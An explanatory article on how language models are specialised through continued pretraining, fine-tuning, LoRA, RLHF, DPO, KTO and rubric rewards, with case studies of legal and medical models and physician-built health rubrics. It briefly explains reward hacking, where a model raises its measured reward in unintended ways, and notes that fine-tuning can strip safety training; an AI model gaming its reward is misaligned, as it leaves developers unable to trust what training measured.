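# Specialising language models with human feedback and continual learning, and what it does to their safety

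## How a general language model is made into a specialist

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a wide range of text, after which it can write passably about most subjects. They then specialise it by training it further for a narrower job, such as drafting contracts, answering patients' questions or editing code. This training may use text from the field, examples of good answers, or judgements of the model's answers by experts and ordinary users. Some developers do this once, while others continue for as long as the product is on sale.

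Before specialising begins, a language model already has general knowledge, a manner of talking to people and, in most commercial models, a trained habit of declining dangerous requests. Further training can disturb any of these, and the model learns from wrong feedback as efficiently as from good feedback. Researchers usually compare the specialised model with the base model, meaning the model as it was before specialising, whether that was a raw text predictor or a finished chatbot.

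### Training on text and examples

Every language model starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous collection of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to each token that really comes next. Written out, training lowers this loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1))

T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave to the correct token w_t after reading the tokens before it. A token given a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum, and one given 1% adds 4.6.

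The pretraining loss does not reward helpful answers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a purely pretrained GPT-3, which may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because such a sentence is most likely to come from an exam paper. A user can specialise a model without changing its weights by putting instructions and examples in the prompt, or by having a search system add relevant documents to the prompt.

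Continued pretraining trains an existing model with the same loss as the original pretraining, but on a large body of text from one field, such as case law or medical journals. The method suits a base model that lacks knowledge of the field. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work from 2020 in which such training improved performance in the domain but could degrade general abilities. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a simple remedy. The trainers raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) again after its decline at the end of pretraining, and they mix a small share of the original text into the new, which is called replay. With this method, models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned from new collections of text while getting almost no worse on the old. Replay is easiest for the company that did the pretraining, since outsiders who adapt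 its model seldom have the original text and must find a substitute.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs much less data than pretraining. Each example pairs a request with a good answer written by a person or another model, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. Trainers use the same next-token loss as in pretraining but usually leave the request out of it, so that the model learns to answer questions and not to predict them (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They also update the model in smaller steps by lowering the learning rate. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

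Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, and its limits follow from that. CSET points out that good examples are expensive, that the standard method cannot mark an answer as especially bad, and that a model which copies people will copy their mistakes.

Continued pretraining and SFT can both alter every weight in the network, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a pair of small matrices beside each large one, so that a weight matrix W becomes

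W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and B and A are the new matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, and together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reported cutting the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

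LoRA trains only a small set of added matrices, so how well it works depends on how much the model has to learn. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized SFT datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. LoRA would therefore work well for training on a few thousand legal questions and answers, but might not for continued pretraining on billions of tokens of case law.

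### Training on comparisons

Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. A physician can often see quickly which of two replies to a patient is better, but composing an ideal reply would take far longer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to train a model. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, set the pattern for later systems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail.

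OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI used the answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then, for each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because an ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much the contractors would like the answer. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without anyone having to read them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

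To get from choices to scores, the reward model relies on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have the same score, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

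The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality, which is a simplification. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If 73 raters in 100 prefer answer A, the reward model should learn a reward gap of about 1 between the two answers, whether the other 27 were careless or had a good reason. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether they had captured only the tastes of particular contractors. Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the others' choices with 69.6%, a small drop.

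A reward model is only an estimate, and a language model under pressure to score well can find answers that it overrates. Raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not want is reward hacking. To limit it, RLHF sets a price on moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it came out of SFT. Training tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and also predicts how much a model forgets. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the new model than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,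 give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice training only approaches this solution, because nobody can add up the scores of all possible answers, but a toy case is easy to work through.

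Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each half the time. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. With β = 1, the formula multiplies A's share by e, about 2.72, and leaves B's unchanged, so A's share of the new total is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. Halving β to 0.5 raises A's multiplier to e², about 7.39, and its share to 88%. The model still sometimes answers B because always answering A would increase the penalty by more than the reward. With β = 1 and A at 73%, the expected reward is 0.73 and the KL divergence is 0.11, for a net of 0.62. If the model always answered A, the reward would be 1 and the divergence 0.69, for a net of 0.31.

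At β = 1, the new model gives A exactly as often as the raters would choose it. A smaller β exaggerates their preference. At β = 0.1, if 73% of the raters prefer A, the model gives A 99.995% of the time. This helps when the raters are right, but when they are wrong, or when the question has two reasonable answers, the model ends up far more one-sided than the raters.

The result also depends on the reference probabilities. If the reference model had produced A only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise its probability to just under 3% at β = 1 and to about 7% at β = 0.5. Moderate rewards mostly reweight what a model was already likely to produce, which is a good reason to do SFT first.

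PPO is on-policy because it trains the model on answers that its current version produced. SFT on other people's answers is off-policy, since the model has to imitate text it might never have written.

### The alignment tax

The contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

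The model also got worse at tasks nobody had meant to change. With plain PPO it fell behind GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of ability an "alignment tax" and worried that it would tempt developers to skip alignment. Their best remedy was a form of replay, in which they ran ordinary pretraining updates on general text alongside the reinforcement learning updates. This reduced the losses on all the tests without lowering the contractors' ratings, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β, the more obvious fix, worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. A likely reason is that a stronger KL penalty holds back every change, including the intended ones, while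 replay trains the old abilities directly.

During InstructGPT's training, the contractors put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful, and the finished model mostly did what users told it. When a prompt asked for toxic text, the model's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

### Other kinds of feedback

RLHF in its original form is awkward to run, with two or more large models in play and fresh answers to generate all the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and turned it round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model's probabilities:

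r(x, y) = β log(new probability / reference probability) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, leaving a loss that can be computed from the language model and its reference copy. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on summaries and short dialogues. The usual drawback is that the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, which becomes less suited to the model as the model changes. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning has continued to prevail over these simpler methods, but acknowledges that the reason is hard to quantify.

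Both methods need pairs of answers, but most products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. It uses the same log-ratio as DPO for the reward, but compares it with a reference point, roughly the model's average movement away from its starting point, rather than with a rival answer. The shape of the loss comes from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people weigh gains and losses. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it still matched DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers. KTO makes ordinary users' reactions usable as training data, but it does not make them more reliable, because users may give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that pleases them.

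Experts can give more than a yes or no by writing a rubric for each prompt, which lists what a good answer must contain and what it must avoid, and gives every item a weight. A second language model then checks an answer against the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the reward is the weight of the good points present plus the weight of the faults avoided, divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a patient's message about chest pain might have 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medicines and −2 for recommending a dose without knowing the patient's history. An answer that advises emergency care, doesn't ask about medicines and recommends no dose scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the items into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and uses a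 language model to draft them from a reference answer, which costs less than having an expert write them.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on a program to check the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Most legal and medical questions can't be checked this way, but rubrics can provide a reward for them. Where a program can check the answer, the two kinds of reward can be combined, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a case in which the combination outperformed either alone.

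### Post-training since InstructGPT

Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, has grown a great deal since 2022. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run used less than 2% of the computation that went into GPT-3. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. The data has changed too. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million supervised fine-tuning examples, most of them written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and finally verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts.

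Several developers now take one model after supervised fine-tuning, train copies of it into experts on different domains, and then merge the experts through on-policy distillation. A single student model writes answers, and the expert for the relevant domain supplies the training target. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used nine experts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten. These recipes make specialising a stage in building a general model, rather than something done after its release. Lambert adds that labs are far from unanimous about the method.

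### Continual learning, forgetting and drift

Continual learning means training one model repeatedly while trying to keep what it learned before. The term covers three practices that differ in the kind of new data they use.

In the classic form of continual learning, a model learns one domain after another, such as law, then medicine, then code. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as a low total loss over all the tasks in the sequence, although each round of training uses data from a different distribution.

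Periodically refreshing a general model with recent text is gentler than moving it to a new field. An early example, *TimeLMs* (2022), set out to retrain a language model on new Twitter posts every three months. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested the idea on six models, using only text from after each model's cutoff date, and reached more optimistic conclusions about forgetting than earlier research. New web pages resemble the old ones a model trained on, so a refresh probably provides some replay automatically, which a sudden move to medical records would not.

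Updates from live use are the least common. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that models are still mostly improved offline, and that a deployed model learns nothing from the work it does. One exception is Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which uses its users' reactions to train a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours.

All three practices risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model trains on something new. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since at least 1989. It happens because the same weights serve old and new tasks, while the loss function covers only the new data. Chen and colleagues review defences that replay old data, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or put new learning in separate parameters.

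LoRA resembles the last of these, and it does tend to forget less. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, models trained with LoRA scored 0.617 on a measure of what they had retained, against 0.545 with full fine-tuning. For mathematics the scores were nearly equal (0.616 and 0.613). *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with LoRA even among models that fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more.

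How much forgetting a study finds also depends on how it measures forgetting. Most studies compare average scores before and after training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They instead count the individual questions that the model got right before training and wrong after. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly both before and after, but loses 15 old correct answers and gains 15 new ones, its average stays the same, while the question-by-question count shows 15% forgotten. They then subtract the amount that lucky guesses would produce, which is 3 points in this example if each question has four options, leaving 12%.

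Under this stricter measure, models that developers had specialised through continued pretraining, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, showed low to moderate forgetting across most kinds of knowledge. Forgetting was noticeably greater in the mathematics models and somewhat less in larger models. This is milder than much of the academic literature suggests. But a large laboratory made these models with access to its own pretraining data, and the result may not hold for a small firm that trains on a narrow collection without replay. The measure also doesn't show whether a lost answer is gone from the model or only harder to bring out.

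Specialisation drift is any unintended change in a model's other behaviour as it trains for a domain. It may affect tone, length, how well the model follows instructions or what it refuses to do, and it can happen without any loss of ability. Harmon and colleagues saw a harmless case in which a coding model, asked who was president of the United States, might answer and then add a piece of code. The model had kept the knowledge, but its training on code had affected its reply to an unrelated question. Safety training can shift in the same way, and CSET notes that further fine-tuning has sometimes removed it by accident.

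## Legal and medical models trained further on domain text

Law and medicine are natural candidates for continued pretraining because each has a large body of public text and its own vocabulary. In 2024 the company Equall and its academic partners released two legal models, SaulLM-54B and SaulLM-141B, after specialising every stage of the training. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process. The models are old by now, but the question of how much of the improvement comes from the domain text also applies to newer specialist models.

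### How Equall trained SaulLM

Equall started from Mixtral, a pair of open models from the French company Mistral. Each layer of a Mixtral model contains eight sub-networks, called "experts", and the model uses only two of them for each token, so the larger Mixtral uses about 44 billion of its 141 billion parameters at each step.

For continued pretraining, the team collected about 520 billion tokens of English-language legal text from the United States, Europe, Australia and elsewhere. About 400 billion of these came from legal web pages, and the rest included court opinions, statutes, patents and company filings. To clean the text, the team removed page numbers and other artifacts of PDF files, near-duplicates, and documents to which a small model trained on clean legal text assigned very low probability.

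To limit forgetting, about 2% of the training mix was replay from general sources such as Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and GitHub. Another 5% was mathematics, because an earlier, smaller SaulLM was weaker at reasoning. The mix also contained instructions with answers, so that the model continued to train on the conversation format alongside legal text.

For SFT, the team used about a million general instructions, plus legal dialogues generated by Mixtral's chat versions. In these, a user asks about a legal document, the assistant restates the question with details such as the document's type and date, and the user then asks for the reasoning.

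The last stage was DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Some pairs came from general public datasets. For the legal pairs, the team generated artificial scenarios with several answers, and the largest Mixtral chat model chose the best answer based on factual accuracy, relevance and logical coherence. Colombo and colleagues describe this stage as alignment with human preferences, but no lawyer chose between the legal answers. Because the judging model is from the same family as the base model, it can make the new model apply Mixtral's existing knowledge more consistently but can't correct mistakes about the law that Mixtral would also make.

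### What each stage added

The main test was LegalBench-Instruct, which covers six kinds of legal reasoning, such as spotting the issue in a set of facts or recalling a rule. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each possible answer, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common one. Both SaulLM models beat the Mixtral chat models of the same size, and Colombo and colleagues also report better results than the versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B available in May 2024.

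To isolate the effect of continued pretraining, the team trained the smaller Mixtral on the same SFT and DPO data but skipped the pretraining on legal text. The version that included this pretraining scored about 7% higher, with gains in every category of task. But the version without it also beat Mistral's own chat model, so SFT and DPO account for part of SaulLM's overall lead.

The evidence for DPO is weaker. After DPO, the smaller SaulLM improved on most tasks in three of five categories, but in the other two it got worse on more tasks than it improved on. Colombo and colleagues attribute many of the losses on interpretation tasks to longer answers that the automatic scorer failed to parse. They may be right, but preference training would still have made the model wordier. The larger model, with 141 billion parameters, did worse than the smaller one on roughly a fifth of the tasks in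 three categories.

Despite the replay, both models followed general instructions slightly less well than their rivals. The evaluation covered legal tasks but did not test refusals, which domain training can also weaken.

The 7% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, most of the legal text was public, and Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that the base models had probably seen it already. Some of it came from the Pile, a public collection made for pretraining general models. Second, the same group had written the LegalBench-Instruct prompts for its earlier legal model. If that wording suits SaulLM better than Mixtral, some of the apparent legal skill is only familiarity with the prompt.

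### Medical models against their own base models

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) found in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that prompt wording matters a great deal in medicine. They compared ten medical language models made by other developers, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with their base models. The models in each pair differed only in their medical training.

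The team chose a prompt separately for every model and every set of questions. For tests with three worked examples in the prompt, it tried up to 110 combinations of format and examples (11 formats and 10 sets of examples) on practice questions and kept the best. It then measured both models on new questions. To test whether chance could explain the gap between them, it drew 10,000 random samples from the test questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap for each. It counted a medical model as better only if the middle 95% of these gaps lay entirely above zero.

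The check matters because many medical tests are short. The anatomy test has 135 questions, so a medical model that answers 81 correctly scores 60% and a base model that answers 77 correctly scores 57%. That four-question difference could easily be due to chance.

| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Base model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-type questions, no examples in the prompt | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
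| Exam-type questions, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam-type questions, after fine-tuning both models | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both models | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The medical models did worst on clinical notes with three examples in the prompt, but this result comes from only 30 comparisons (ten models on three datasets), of which they won 8, tied 5 and lost 17. One dataset tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage in a patient's notes, and the other two test whether it knows what an abbreviation stands for. Longer notes didn't fit into most models' prompts together with the examples. The result counts against these models, but it is little evidence of whether they can summarise a patient's history.

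Medical training also seems to have damaged some models' ability to answer in the required form more than their medical knowledge. Jeong and colleagues gave credit only when a model's text matched the right answer. When they instead forced each model to pick one of the answer letters, the medical models' loss rate fell from 34.8% to 14.6% on exam-type questions without examples, and from 56.7% to 43.3% on clinical notes with three examples. BioMedGPT-LM went from losing on all eight note datasets to winning on half of them. It had often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text, partly because its makers had not fully documented the prompt it needed. The medical models won only a minority of comparisons under either scoring method.

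### From 70.5% to 9.4%

Developers of medical models had reported much better results, and an earlier version of the study shows how this could happen. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested seven medical models on exam-type questions without examples. They first imitated a common way of comparing models. They found the prompt that worked best for the medical model, gave the base model the same prompt, and counted any higher score for the medical model as a win. The medical models won 70.5% of these comparisons. They won 9.4% when the researchers chose a prompt separately for each model and applied the check for chance.

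The best prompts for two models could differ only in formatting. For one set of clinical questions, the medical model Clinical-Camel did best with "Question" between pairs of asterisks and an equals sign after it, while its base model, Llama 2 70B, did best with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. Across the exam-type tests with three examples, Clinical-Camel had no significant wins over Llama 2 70B when each model had its own prompt, but won 54.5% of the time when both used Clinical-Camel's.

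The comparisons outside the 9.4% can include ties as well as wins for the base models. In the 2025 version of the same experiment, the share of wins fell from 74.2% to 9.0%, and more than half of all comparisons were ties. A short test can produce a tie even when there is a real gain of a point or two. On clinical notes the share of wins fell less, from 60% to 28%.

Medical text did help when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the exam datasets, using LoRA. The medical models then never lost, although their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. Those built on the newer Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on Llama 2, as one would expect if newer base models had already learned more medicine. On clinical notes, fine-tuning made nearly all the pairs indistinguishable.

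One model, BioMistral, did beat its base model on exam-type questions, both with and without examples in the prompt. Its developers made it by further pretraining Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model on open-access biomedical articles. But its scores were still low, and on clinical notes it lost to the base model more often than it won.

Jeong and colleagues suggest an explanation for these results: the general models had probably already seen much of the text used for the specialist training. Almost all the medical models had trained mainly on articles from PubMed, the public index of biomedical research, and the open collections that developers use to pretrain general models often include PubMed too. The study covered only questions with fixed answers, so it leaves open whether the same training improves advice to patients or the drafting of medical documents.

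### A German medical model

The case for continued pretraining is stronger when the base model has seen less of the material. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) applied it to German medical text and called the resulting models DeFineMed. They did this because data protection rules push German hospitals towards models that run on their own computers, and these have to be small.

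The team built their corpus by filtering the German part of a large web collection. A Mixtral model labelled about 260,000 documents as medical or not. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, then ran it on all 428 million documents and kept 7.3 million. They then trained three chat models on this text for two passes.

On four German medical tests, Mistral 7B's average score rose from 49.7% to 56.3% after further training, Qwen2.5 7B's from 59.1% to 64.9%, and Mistral Small 24B's from 71.9% to 73.5%. The 1.6-point gain for Mistral Small 24B is about as large as the standard error of each score, so it could be due to chance. As the largest model, it started with the most knowledge and had the least to gain. BioMistral, which was trained mostly on English text, averaged 43.6%, lower than all three base models.

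A good part of DeFineMed's improvement probably came from practice in German rather than from medical content. As a control, the team trained another copy of Qwen2.5 on the same amount of random German web text, in which fewer than 1% of the documents were about medicine. Its average still rose by 2.6 points, nearly half the gain from the medical text.

Continued pretraining also weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. Doll and colleagues tried to repair this through model merging, which combines the weights of two models without training. They merged each medical model with its original chat model by spherical linear interpolation:

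W = [sin((1 − t)θ) W_base + sin(tθ) W_medical] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t sets the mixture, from the base model at t = 0 to the medical model at t = 1. When the angle is small, the formula is close to an ordinary weighted average. The team used different values of t in different layers, hoping to keep both the medical model's new knowledge and the base model's behaviour.

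Merging raised the average test scores a little further, to 56.5%, 65.3% and 74.9%. The team then used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare written answers to medical questions. It rated the merged Qwen2.5's answers above the original's in 66% of cases. Qwen2.5's win rate against the much larger Mistral Small rose from 9% before specialising to 31% after merging.

The merged version of Mistral Small, however, lost to its base model in this comparison, even though its test scores had risen by 3 points. GPT-4.1 checked 216 answers from each model for errors and flagged mixed languages in 207 from the merged Mistral 7B, compared with 12 from the original. In both of the smaller models, hallucinations and overconfidence became less common, while answers became longer. A language model's judgement of German medical answers is not equivalent to a physician's, but a difference in language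 mixing this large is unlikely to be a matter of taste. A multiple-choice test would have missed it, because a model can pick the right letter and still write an answer that a patient can't read.

### When domain text is worth the cost

A model learns most from continued pretraining on text it predicts badly. A base model already trained several times on a public court judgment will predict much of it well, so further training on it changes little. The model has more to learn from private records, recent material and text in less common languages. Few developers publish their pretraining data, so it is usually unknown how much of the domain text a base model has already been trained on. The only reliable way to check whether further training helped is to compare the resulting model directly with the base model.

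Hospital records are the clearest example of private text. Jiang, Sangwon and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and 627 billion tokens of web text. The models have at most 7 billion parameters. After further training on particular hospital tasks, they did better than general models used without further training. This supports the argument for private text, but the task training must have helped too, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

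In finance, newer projects mostly continue the pretraining of open general models instead of training specialist models from scratch, as *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (2025) reports. The earlier BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion parameters, was trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. It later scored 43% on a test of questions about financial reports, where GPT-4 scored 69–76%, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025).

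This has worked at least for older and smaller base models. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that FinPythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, gained an average of 8.3 points on financial tasks after training on about 24 billion tokens, and kept its general abilities. *Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025) reports that FinLLaMA, a financial version of Llama 3 8B, beat its base model on several tasks. About a quarter of FinLLaMA's training mix was general text, a much larger share than SaulLM used.

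Financial text may also cause little forgetting. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of company filings, and their loss on general text stayed flat. This is encouraging, but the study didn't measure the models' behaviour in conversation, which can change even when loss on general text doesn't.

### Specialists against frontier models

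A hospital or law firm that can use an outside service can instead buy access to the strongest general model. *LexRubric* (2026) tested general and legal models on open-ended tasks in Chinese law. Frontier general models beat most legal models, probably because they were larger and newer. The exception was LegalOne-8B, a small legal model that scored 65.14% and beat several general ones. SaulLM-54B did very badly, but it had trained on English text about other legal systems, so the result mainly shows how narrow its specialisation was.

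Recent medical comparisons also tend to favour general models. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), which used photographs of wounds, ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%. Both versions of Google's medical model MedGemma failed to beat Gemma 3, its non-medical counterpart. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tested models on long medical dialogues covering several hospital admissions, and the medical models did not consistently beat the best general ones. The largest MedGemma scored well mainly because it declined to answer questions that had no answer in the record, but it was still weak at combining facts from different admissions.

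Medical training can make a model worse at medical language. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. UltraMedical did worse on both and was more overconfident about medical terms. According to the study, the fine-tuning had put too much weight on the parts of the network that respond to jargon, but had not reorganised the model's internal knowledge.

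*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often outperformed general ones on the types of medical image the specialists had trained on, but transferred poorly to rare types. Lightly fine-tuning the general models often removed that advantage, so an organisation with some images of its own may not need to start from a medical model.

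*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, is the most disputed comparison. It tested two clinical assistants that physicians already use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against general models. Those were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider in open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the clinical tools 62.6% and 61.3%.

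One of the journal's reviewers accepted that general models might well score higher on standard tests, but thought the study's design too flawed to support its conclusions. The study also can't settle whether medical training helps, because finished products differ in their underlying models, search systems and instructions, any of which could explain the gap. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, argues instead that the risks of biomedical work call for specialised models. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical journal publisher JMIR, found few independent evaluations of whether general or specialised models improve patients' health.

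## Physicians' feedback and ChatGPT's answers about health

The developers of BioMistral and similar models tried to teach them medicine with more medical text. OpenAI's health programme instead relies on physicians, who review what the company's general models write about health. OpenAI uses their reviews to define a good answer. By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were bringing health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

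### From physicians' opinions to a score

More than 260 physicians, from 60 countries and 26 specialties, review example answers to health questions for OpenAI. By June 2026 they had reviewed over 700,000, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). They judge whether an answer is accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious. They also note where it misses important context, sounds too confident or should recommend seeing a doctor. OpenAI turns this feedback into rubrics that a language model can apply to new answers.

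Outsiders can inspect the rubrics of HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the test contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians. Each conversation has its own rubric, and the rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in all. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

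One of the conversations is about insulin treatment and a patient's worries about needles. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, includes one of the criteria for this conversation, which gives an answer 5 points for explaining why the patient needs insulin. Suppose the other criteria give 4 points for explaining how to watch for low blood sugar, 3 for addressing the fear of needles, and −6 for telling the patient to change the dose without asking the prescriber. The maximum score is then 12. An answer that explains the need for insulin and the monitoring but ignores the needles scores 9, or 75%. If it also tells the patient to raise the dose whenever they feel unwell, it scores 3, or 25%.

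HealthBench divides an answer's points by the total positive points only. The usual training formula, which also gives credit for faults avoided, would score the same two answers at 15/18 and 9/18, or 0.83 and 0.50. The dangerous advice would then lower the score by a third of the scale instead of half, and an empty answer would still get 0.33. Two developers could therefore use the same physicians' rubric and give a model quite different incentives to avoid harm.

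OpenAI checked the grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts. It agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It is therefore a fair substitute for one more physician, but it can't settle questions on which physicians disagree.

The HealthBench Consensus subset avoids most of these questions. According to *RubricsTree* (2026), it keeps only criteria on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as referring an emergency or responding properly to uncertainty. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 scores between 94% and 97% on this subset, so the models now differ little on it. Most of the remaining difference between their scores on the full test must come from criteria on which the physicians agreed less.

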